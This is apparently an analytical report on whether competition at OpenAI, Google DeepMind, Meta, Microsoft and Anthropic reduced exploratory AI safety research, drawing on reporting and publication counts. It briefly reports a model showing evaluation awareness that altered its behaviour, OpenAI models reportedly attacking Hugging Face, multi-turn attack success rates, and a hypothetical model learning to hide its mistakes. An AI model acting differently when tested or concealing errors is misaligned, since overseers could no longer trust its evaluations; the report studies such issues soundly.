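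Rivals release models so often that almost any date falls within weeks of a launch, so a team's breakup near a launch would be weak evidence that the launch caused it. Mission Alignment is the only team OpenAI broke up soon after a known code red, and it had just seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

The four teams that OpenAI dissolved, or reportedly dissolved, also did very different work. Superalignment did exploratory safety research. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Mission Alignment's job, according to Platformer, was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, although some journalists call the team the successor to Superalignment. Preparedness assessed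 catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, which is mostly applied safety work. Counting all four as research teams therefore overstates how many research teams were lost.

### What OpenAI promised Superalignment

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

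The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that they could trust it, and then run it at a huge scale to solve the rest of the problem. In Daniel Filan's podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year, and probably wouldn't exceed 100 within the four years, because most of its growth would come from running more automated researchers on more chips. Denying the team compute would therefore do more damage than denying it staff.

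The promise was weaker than the 20% figure suggested, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Leike said this included chips on order, so it was a large amount, but it left out anything OpenAI ordered later. If the company's compute then quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of the new total. Leike expected to be able to get more if the team found a good use for it.

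OpenAI also gave no schedule. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. If the compute secured by July 2023 was 100 units, the team might have expected 20 units in the first year, 5 units in each of the four years, or 1 or 2 units a year until a very large final installment.

According to six sources, the team never got close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Executives also routinely rejected its requests for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one,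 but a source said the lack of compute kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't broken its word. On the most lenient schedule, one unit in the first year was enough. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute, so compute used elsewhere might have counted. It made neither argument to Kahn because it didn't respond to his questions. But the promise gave the researchers very little protection if OpenAI could keep it while turning down nearly every extra request.

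### The boardroom dispute

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (CNN, 2024). Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

Leike's complaint seems to describe commercial pressure, but Kahn's sources also pointed to the loss of Sutskever's influence. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, the board rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five sources said the safety team's access to compute got worse after that. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win it a larger share. Another source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

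If the five are right, the decline dates fairly precisely to a fight over who ran the company. Blaming a rival for the drop in the team's compute after late 2023 would then be wrong, or at best half right. Competition probably still mattered, since OpenAI would have had less reason to refuse the team's requests if it had not needed the chips for products and new models. I think the most likely explanation is that demand for compute meant somebody had to go without, and after November Superalignment had nobody powerful to argue for it. That fits Cyert and March's view that organizations look for savings in departments with little power.

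Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the vested equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never done so and would change the terms. The threat may have kept some critics quiet, but it could also have discouraged people from correcting those who spoke.

Even the order of events is uncertain. Kahn reports that after Leike left, OpenAI told the 25 or so remaining members of the team that it was being disbanded. But the company told CNN that it had begun to dissolve the team in "recent weeks". If so, the breakup may have been one reason the leaders left, rather than a consequence of their leaving.

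### How many researchers stayed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still there by August 2024. His estimate covers long-term safety staff across the company, including people outside Superalignment. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have relied partly on what former colleagues told him. He described the exits as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest.

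Collin Burns, who had been leading Superalignment's work on generalization, was one of those who left. The project was meant to find out whether a model trained on easy problems that people can check would also behave well on problems too hard for people to check. When the person leading a line of research leaves, the company may lose more than one person's work. But Kokotajlo said that some of the researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much time they spent on it.

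The company's stated priorities also changed. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development, and less on theories about how to make future models safe. Their statement is the clearest sign in these years that OpenAI was moving from exploratory safety research to applied work, because they ran the company. They defended the shift as the better way to make AI safe, and they may have believed that regardless of what their competitors were doing.

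The shift could eventually weaken applied work too. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from people who were studying how to control future ones.

The AGI Readiness team lost people in a similar way that autumn. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, saying he wanted more freedom to publish. Rosie Campbell, another member, also left. According to Piedmont Exedra, she later testified in court that OpenAI had offered her team other jobs, but that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. In such a case, the research ends even though the company can truthfully say it laid nobody off.

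### The case for integration

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. According to Maxwell Zeff in Wired, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. Chen wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

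Timing is the strongest part of his argument. Suppose a training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes. A safety researcher who works with the training team might notice in the first week, when the method is still easy to change. A separate team that receives the finished model might not notice until a few days before launch, when the company has to choose between a delay and a rushed fix. Shorter release cycles give the separate team even less time.

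A separate team can also be easy to ignore. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) argues that such a team's warnings may be filed without anyone acting on them, and that the people who know the models best don't write the assessments. In 2024, safety experts told The Information that isolating Superalignment from other researchers might have been a mistake all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic".

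The breakup of an earlier alignment team at OpenAI coincided with a large expansion of part of its work. Leike told Filan that half the team worked on current models and half on problems that had not yet arisen. After ChatGPT's success, the work on current models moved to many other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds.

But OpenAI kept the other half together as what became Superalignment. Leike still wanted it close to the product teams because if its methods were any good, they should help align GPT-5. This arrangement spread applied work across the company and gave exploratory researchers their own group, which seems to me better than either full integration or full separation.

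### The case for a separate team

Chen's argument is about launches, so it makes a much stronger case for integrating applied safety work than for integrating research that isn't tied to a launch. Faster releases could be a reason to keep exploratory researchers separate.

Suppose a safety group of 60 people has 720 person-months a year, and each release needs 90 of them for testing and safeguards. With four releases a year, 360 person-months remain for open-ended work. With seven, only 90 remain, a fall of 75%, even though nobody has left and no executive has ordered cuts. If competition caused the faster releases, it would have reduced exploratory research without any sudden crisis. Staff in a separate exploratory group would be harder to reassign to release work.

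The company could also save time by testing less. If it halved the work on each release, seven releases would take 315 person-months and leave 405 for research, more than before. There is some evidence that OpenAI cut testing. Windows Central relays a report that staff had less time and fewer resources to find dangers before OpenAI released its o3 model, as DeepSeek and others caught up. In that case competition harmed applied safety work, but the report doesn't cover exploratory research.

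A separate safety team can also report bad news more easily. Critics of the July merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. When one vice president runs both safety and research, she can settle a disagreement between them before anyone more senior hears about it. Still, no team inside a company is fully independent. Leike said that even Superalignment was poorly placed to audit OpenAI's models and that outsiders should do it.

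Earlier in 2026, Altman had handed direct oversight of safety to Chen so that he could concentrate on raising capital and building data centers, according to reporting by The Information cited in Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Threat rigidity predicts that leaders under pressure will centralize decisions, but Altman did the opposite. Delegation might have given safety staff a leader with more time for them, or it might have moved their problems further from the person with the most power to solve them.

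Repeated reorganization may do harm whichever structure is better. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months of a planned four years. Amabile and Conti found that people whose working groups had broken up reported less creative work. Open-ended research probably depends more than most research on colleagues who know each other's half-finished ideas. TNW, citing the Financial Times, reports that the reshuffles at OpenAI had frustrated staff by August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a Wired report that the alignment teams for the company's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization".

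None of this shows that OpenAI merged the teams to weaken safety. Gizmodo, which mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, conceded that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to speed up launches. In a young industry, the places where a company needs safety staff may simply keep changing.

### Was Preparedness disbanded?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. The newspaper said OpenAI called this "streamlining" ahead of its share sale. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

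In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added the denial to its article but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of work by subject.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a team. A set of specialists who report directly to the head of all safety work, with no head of Preparedness in between, could be called either a team or what is left of one. It would be more useful to know how many people worked on Preparedness before and after July, but neither side has said. TNW objects that under the new arrangement no single group sees all the catastrophic risks together, so people outside the company can't tell whom to hold responsible.

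The change could even be a small gain for exploratory research. Scandinaro now studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, a more open-ended subject than most of what Preparedness worked on.

### Telling the two readings apart

Headcount would help answer this question only if it were broken down by the work people do. If 20 of the 25 former Superalignment members had still spent most of their time on long-range alignment a year later, the breakup would have reduced that research only slightly. If all 25 had stayed but spent their time testing products, OpenAI would have lost its exploratory research despite keeping its safety staff. Kokotajlo's estimate covers only departures, so we can't use it to distinguish these cases.

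Compute matters at least as much, because the Superalignment plan relied on it so heavily. The only recent clue is from August 2026, when OpenAI had paused many training and evaluation runs until they met a stricter security standard and said it was "prioritizing safety and alignment workloads". This is mildly encouraging, but OpenAI did not say how much compute those workloads received, and they might all have been applied rather than exploratory.

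In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical. This suggests that integrated safety staff, or at least their managers, could still influence decisions. However, only weeks earlier OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so the company had unusually strong reasons for caution. A better test would be whether it slowed down over an unwelcome finding when there had been no recent incident and a rival was about to launch.

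The last test is whether anyone continued the team's research. In 2023 OpenAI said Superalignment would study how to use AI to help people supervise other AI, how models generalize from easy to hard problems, and how to automate searches for bad behavior and for its causes inside a model. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods could catch them. Outsiders can look for these subjects in OpenAI's later papers, but a missing paper may mean only that the company chose not to publish. Leike told Filan that "we have to tell the public" if the team missed its four-year goal, which has a deadline of July 2027.

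## What did Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic do when rivals pulled ahead?

OpenAI's boardroom dispute makes it hard to tell how much competition contributed to its safety team's losses. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic worked in the same market without a similar public dispute, so they make a useful comparison. For each company, this section describes the shock, what leaders ordered, and what happened to exploratory research in general and to safety research.

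Many of the best-known cuts at these companies hit ethics or trust and safety teams. These teams mainly do applied safety work, reviewing products and dealing with abuse, so cuts to them are weak evidence about what happens to open-ended research.

### Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google declared a code red within weeks. According to Goldman, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of the company's search engine. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* quotes a New York Times report that Google reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. The reassignments were to last until a conference the following May.

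The Google case offers the most direct evidence here that a company under competitive threat moved safety staff to product work. But the report gives no numbers, and Google's trust and safety staff mostly dealt with harmful content and abuse. Some of them may also have spent those months making the new chatbot safer, which would be their normal job on a new product.

Pichai later said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, because the product still had many problems. If so, the delay came partly from caution, and ChatGPT gave Google more to lose by being cautious. But he said this in 2025, when Google was catching up and had good reason to describe its slow start as prudence.

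In April 2023 Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into what Google DeepMind calls "a single, focused team". According to *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025), the merged lab now concentrates more on building Google's Gemini models than on the foundational research both labs used to do. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

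The clearest example is the group behind AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nolan cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year. Some moved to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, which are long-term research too. DeepMind was also gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science.

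Open-ended research therefore continues at DeepMind, but it is no longer central. The AlphaFold reassignments came more than two years after the code red, too late to count as an emergency measure.

### A safety team that nearly doubled

DeepMind's AGI safety team, which works on technical ways to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, nearly doubled in about 20 months after the code red began. By its own count, it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in roughly the first eight months of 2024. This is the strongest evidence in these cases that a competitive crisis doesn't have to shrink safety research.

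In August 2024 the team put its size at only 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, which implies a gain of about 14 to 24. Its share of the lab probably rose too. Zeki Data, which tracks AI hiring, estimates that DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, as Nolan reports. At that rate, the lab would have grown by about half in those 20 months. The comparison is rough because 27% is an average over several years, and Zeki may define the lab differently from the safety team.

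The growth figures also don't separate exploratory research from applied work. The team does applied work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, and demand for those tests was rising. But it also did a lot of interpretability research that no model release required. For example, it gave outside researchers a large set of sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand.

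In early 2025, Google's AGI safety team said that a lack of compute wasn't holding back any of its projects and that people were much scarcer. Most members could choose their own projects if they persuaded the team's head that the work was useful and found enough collaborators. Threat rigidity theory predicts fewer independent projects and more control from above, so if the team's account was accurate, the theory doesn't describe this part of Google. The team was recruiting at the time, so it had reason to present itself well, but it did concede that more urgent matters had given AGI safety a lower priority to at least some degree.

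### From theory to Gemini

By July 2026 the team's work had become more applied, with more focus on "landing things in production" (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). The team used to avoid Gemini's current safety problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It has since set up an area called Deep Alignment, whose researchers look for projects that should help with future systems as well as current ones, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into use.

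Shah and Farquhar explain the change without mentioning rivals. They think current models may resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so progress on aligning today's models could carry over. Early choices about how to train models may also have lasting effects. If AI development moves very quickly, a near-future version of Gemini may do the research that produces its successors.

They also give a scientific reason for the shift in their interpretability work. The team tried sparse autoencoders on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. It has since helped Google build misuse detection into Gemini using probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Replacing a disappointing method with a better one is normal research practice, and the team might have made the same choice without competition.

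Competition could still have contributed indirectly. If rivalry makes models improve faster, safety researchers have less time before they need methods that work on real products. A team could then move towards applied work for sound scientific reasons, even though competition had made that work more urgent.

Some of the team's work remains far from Gemini or any other product. In one project, the team is trying to make debate between AI systems a more reliable way to supervise them. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent can't find the flaw. In the new version, the opponent assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, and the dishonest debater then has to say which probability is wrong. The team also proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world.

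In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) expect a growing fraction of their team's effort to go into implementation, though they plan to keep investing in research on aligning very powerful systems. They admit that their focus on the future probably made them late to some useful work on present models, so the shift may be correcting an earlier imbalance.

If DeepMind's team has kept growing, it could be doing as much exploratory research as before, even with a smaller share of its effort. Neither of the July 2026 accounts gives a headcount, so it is unknown whether DeepMind's exploratory research has grown or shrunk since 2024.

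### Microsoft was ahead when it cut its ethics team

In March 2023 Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but Microsoft had reduced it to about seven in a reorganization in October 2022. The team did applied safety work, helping designers and engineers turn the company's principles for responsible AI into product decisions.

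Competition clearly mattered. In a recording of the October meeting obtained by Platformer, a Microsoft vice president told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. But that meeting took place before ChatGPT came out, and by the following March, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had put it ahead of Google, which was under a code red. Microsoft was pursuing an opportunity, so it is a poor example of a company under threat, but the case suggests that a company in the lead can cut safety staff too.

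Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams. If so, applied safety work may have grown overall even as this team disappeared. There is hardly any evidence about exploratory safety research at Microsoft in those months.

### Meta's research lab

Meta has the longest record of pressure on exploratory research. Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) in 2013 to do open research. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, many of them from the lab. One, who left in 2021, recalled that researchers there used to suggest a project to their manager "and just do it".

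FAIR's troubles began before ChatGPT. In 2022 Meta moved the exploratory research lab into Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, and many researchers left. When ChatGPT then made Meta look far behind, FAIR helped the company catch up by building Llama, a language model that others could download and adapt. But many of the researchers who had worked on Llama left within months, after a fight over compute with another team at Meta.

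In January 2024 Meta put FAIR and its generative AI product team into a single group. Former employees told Goldman that Meta then steadily moved resources towards products and gave FAIR less compute than the generative AI teams. Meta would neither confirm nor deny the compute claim. LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said that having a separate product team freed FAIR to concentrate on long-term questions. His argument is similar to the one for keeping exploratory safety researchers in their own group, and it was reasonable as long as FAIR kept its people and chips.

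Not all of the former staff wanted FAIR to survive. Erik Meijer, whose own team Meta laid off in 2022, told Goldman that companies should fund universities to do fundamental research and keep their own labs close to products. Another former researcher saw the change as temporary: "It's time for exploitation, but exploration will come back very soon."

### DeepSeek and the October cuts

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. The Information reported that Meta responded by setting up four "war rooms". Two studied how DeepSeek had cut costs, one studied its training data, and one looked for ways to redesign Meta's own models. Meta was searching for solutions close to the problem, as Cyert and March would expect, and there is no sign that the war rooms took anyone from safety research.

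Meta released Llama 4 in April, and Goldman reports that critics called the release rushed and saw signs that Meta was falling behind DeepSeek. In June, Meta was setting up a new superintelligence lab and offering dozens of top researchers pay packages of seven to nine figures, according to Fortune (2025). Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* reports that by August Meta had divided its AI work into four teams, including FAIR.

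In October Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in its superintelligence organization. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reports that the cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure. They spared TBD Lab, the new unit training Meta's largest models, and the lab was still hiring. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

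Wang presented this as a cure for bureaucracy, and some employees agreed that the organization was too big. According to R&D World, people familiar with the organization told CNBC that it was "bloated" and that FAIR and the product teams competed for compute. But Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) links the cuts to the AI race, and Axios reports that the reorganization began after Zuckerberg grew worried about a lack of breakthroughs from existing efforts. Meta was making offers of that size at the time, so it can't have been desperate to save on salaries. It concentrated its money and decisions in a smaller group, much as threat rigidity predicts, though that group was pursuing a very ambitious goal.

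The order of events also fits Cyert and March. Meta first looked for fixes close to the product, and made its deepest cuts months later, after those fixes had failed. FAIR had around 1,000 employees in April 2025, but Axios doesn't report how many of the 600 jobs were at FAIR. Losing 100 jobs would have cut its staff by a tenth, and losing 300 by nearly a third. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun planned to leave. He favored AI systems that simulate cause and effect, which he thought might take a decade to mature.

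Meta is therefore the strongest evidence among these cases that competitive pressure reduces exploratory research in general. But most of FAIR's work was on making AI more capable, so the case isn't about exploratory safety research.

### Meta's safety work grew later

Meta had already reorganized its own safety staff. In November 2023 The Information reported that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team, whose work was mostly applied. Most members joined the generative AI product team, and others moved to infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that these people would continue to support it across the company. As with OpenAI's reorganizations, knowing which teams people joined doesn't establish what they spent their time on.

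Applied safety work then became much more visible as Meta tried to catch up. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the superintelligence group's first model and part of an overhaul meant "to keep pace with rivals", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and comes from a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team inside that group, along with an AI security team.

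Meta's testing showed that, before Meta added safeguards, the model probably reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's rules did not allow a launch until it had reduced that risk. Meta also published an unflattering comparison, in which attackers that adapted over several messages succeeded 44.6% of the time against its model, 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

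Nearly all of this was work on one model for one launch. One part, an open-ended exploration of the model's personality and values, comes closer to exploratory research. Another part, on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it), shows how an applied test can raise an exploratory question. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any other model it had examined. Meta followed up and found an effect on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which had influenced the launch.

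Meta kept hiring for security. In June 2026 it recruited three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Axios links the hires to wider alarm about AI safety after Anthropic released and then pulled back its latest models, so Meta may have been responding more to the risk of an accident than to competition.

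Meta's Muse Spark is a closed model, whereas outsiders could download and study Llama. If Meta closed its models to protect a competitive advantage, it reduced the exploratory safety research that other people could do on them, a loss that would not appear in any count of Meta's staff.

### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic is the hardest of the four to compare because it has no well-documented code red. It has faced strong rivals since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, but by early 2026 it was the rival that worried OpenAI's executives.

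Anthropic's safety research has clearly grown. Jan Leike joined within weeks of leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and started a team to continue the kind of work Superalignment had done, including scalable oversight and automated alignment research. In early 2025 DeepMind's safety team thought that Anthropic's was probably substantially larger than its own. Anthropic's interpretability researchers also moved closer to products. In September 2025 the company used their methods to assess the safety of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, so research that had begun without a product deadline now had one, at least in part.

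It is unclear whether these teams grew as fast as the company. Nolan reports Zeki's estimate that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, or to 2.52 times its size each year. At that rate, a safety team of 20 people would have to reach about 50 after one year and 127 after two to keep its share of staff. A team that doubled every year would still lose about a fifth of its share annually. Zeki's figures do not separate alignment or interpretability researchers from the rest.

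### A weaker promise is not a smaller budget

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it has used since 2023 to manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version tied particular levels of capability to particular safeguards and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new version removed the pause commitment.

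Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place without help from others. It didn't list competition between AI companies as a reason. But according to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as a lack of effective regulation.

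The two accounts overlap because a safeguard is often too burdensome for one company alone when its rivals won't adopt it. Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. So competition was one of Anthropic's stated reasons, but the company was responding to years of rivalry rather than an emergency.

The policy is a set of commitments about when to add safeguards or stop. Changing it doesn't take researchers or chips from exploratory work, but it could affect research indirectly. Anthropic credits the old rules with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. If a company has to pause whenever its safeguards fall short, even its sales staff have a reason to want safety research to succeed, and removing that requirement weakens the reason.

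The new version also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. One goal is to start "moonshot R&D" projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems, which sounds more exploratory than any work required to release a model. But the goals aren't binding, and Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement how much money or compute they would get. The company must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which will take staff time, perhaps some of it from people who would otherwise do open-ended work.

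### Four companies and one headcount

| Company and period | Shock | What leaders ordered | Exploratory research in general | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2026 | ChatGPT | Staff moved to AI products; two labs merged | Less central, but growing in some sciences | Some trust and safety staff moved; AGI safety team up about 90% by August 2024, then more applied |
| Microsoft, 2022–2023 | An opportunity to sell OpenAI's models | Faster releases | Little evidence | Ethics team closed (applied) |
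| Meta, 2022–2024 | ChatGPT | New models and a product group | FAIR built Llama, then lost people and influence | Responsible AI team broken up (mostly applied) |
| Meta, 2025–2026 | DeepSeek, then Llama 4's poor reception | War rooms, a new lab, about 600 job cuts | FAIR cut | Applied work grew; exploratory work unknown |
| Anthropic, 2024–2026 | Steady rivalry | Revised safety policy | Unknown | Teams grew; their share is unknown |

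Exploratory research in general declined at both Meta and Google, which supports the broader half of the squeeze claim. The decline took years at both companies, and at Meta it started before the first shock. These cases do not support the narrower half, that exploratory safety research loses more than other work. The safety teams that companies closed or broke up did mostly applied work, and the only team with a substantial exploratory program and published growth figures expanded.

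Spare money may explain this. Google's search business was still very profitable when ChatGPT appeared, and a few dozen safety researchers cost it very little. A poorer company might have treated the same team differently, but none of the four was poor enough to show whether that is true.

The sample is very small. The five rows come from four companies, and two of the rows start with the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft wasn't under threat and Anthropic had no sudden crisis, which leaves Google and Meta. Only Google has a headcount for the relevant kind of team. DeepMind's safety team chose to publish that count itself, and would have had less reason to do so if it had shrunk.

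## What do publication and hiring records show?

Outsiders know the headcount of Google DeepMind's safety team only because the team disclosed it, but they can count papers and job advertisements without a company's help, and several groups have. These counts are good evidence of which safety topics companies favor, but much weaker evidence of what happened after a particular competitive crisis, because most combine several years or cover the whole field.

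### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked at the company, and if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The last column below, which is not from their study, roughly divides the work into exploratory and applied.

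| Topic | Papers | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Mixed |
| Interpretability | 19 | Exploratory |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Applied |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Applied |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Exploratory |
| Honest AI | 3 | Exploratory |
| Safety by design | 2 | Exploratory |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | Applied |
| Model organisms (models that show deception or other bad behavior, for study) | 1 | Exploratory |
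| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Exploratory |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Exploratory |

By this division, 28 papers (35%) were exploratory and 21 (26%) were applied. The other 31 are hard to classify. Work on human feedback includes both the standard method of training chatbots to give answers people rate highly and debate between models, which Delaney and colleagues considered too undeveloped to help with current products. Exploratory research therefore made up between 35% and 74% of the papers, so only the largest changes would be detectable.

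Delaney and colleagues also assessed companies' incentives to pursue each topic, based on its effect on their reputation, its help with regulation, and whether it made products more useful. Companies have good reason to train on human feedback because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. The researchers expected incentives to stay weak for three topics with few or no papers: model organisms, safety by design, and the safety of interacting AI systems. The three companies had published three papers in total on these topics in 31 months. A competitive crisis could hardly reduce this work much, because ordinary incentives had already kept it small. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to train misaligned models deliberately, so its breakup removed one of the few groups with a stated plan to do such work.

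The study gives one total for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether output changed after ChatGPT came out 11 months in. The list could be split by date, but the merger of Google's two labs in April 2023 would distort the comparison. The study leaves out Google Brain's papers from before the merger but counts papers by the same people afterwards, so Google DeepMind's total could rise without anyone doing more safety research. Mistakes also affect small totals more, and Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because faulty code had left out relevant papers.

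### Companies and universities

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched more widely, gathering 9,439 papers on generative AI written at six American universities and five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for safety terms and had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they defined broadly to include bias, privacy and policy. Each institution received credit for a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

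After this adjustment, safety made up 255 of 1,527 corporate papers and 438 of 3,578 academic papers, or about 17% and 12%. These shares are close to the 16% and 12% that Strauss and colleagues give in a footnote. One table in the study would give higher shares, 20% and 14%, because its "All Generative AI" row lists only 1,272 corporate and 3,140 academic papers. That row evidently leaves out the safety papers, since its counts are lower than the totals elsewhere in the study by exactly 255 and 438.

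Companies therefore gave safety a larger share of their published work than universities did, which is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure drives out safety research in general. It is little evidence about exploratory research, because the corporate papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. The study's definition of alignment also includes making a model functional and helpful, which any company would want to do anyway.

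Strauss and colleagues think companies study models in the laboratory too much and products in use too little, which is almost the opposite of the squeeze claim. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-risk settings and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. They blame commercial incentives and a concern with catastrophic risk that leads researchers to see the model itself as the danger. If they are right about the second cause, the topics of corporate safety papers partly reflect what researchers believe, and would even without competition.

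Strauss and colleagues selected papers differently across companies. They included a Google paper only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model" or "transformer", but they counted all research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as generative AI. A theoretical paper about how agents pursue goals could therefore be counted if it came from Anthropic but missed if it came from Google. They also did not collect papers by hand from Meta's website, so they probably undercounted Meta's papers.

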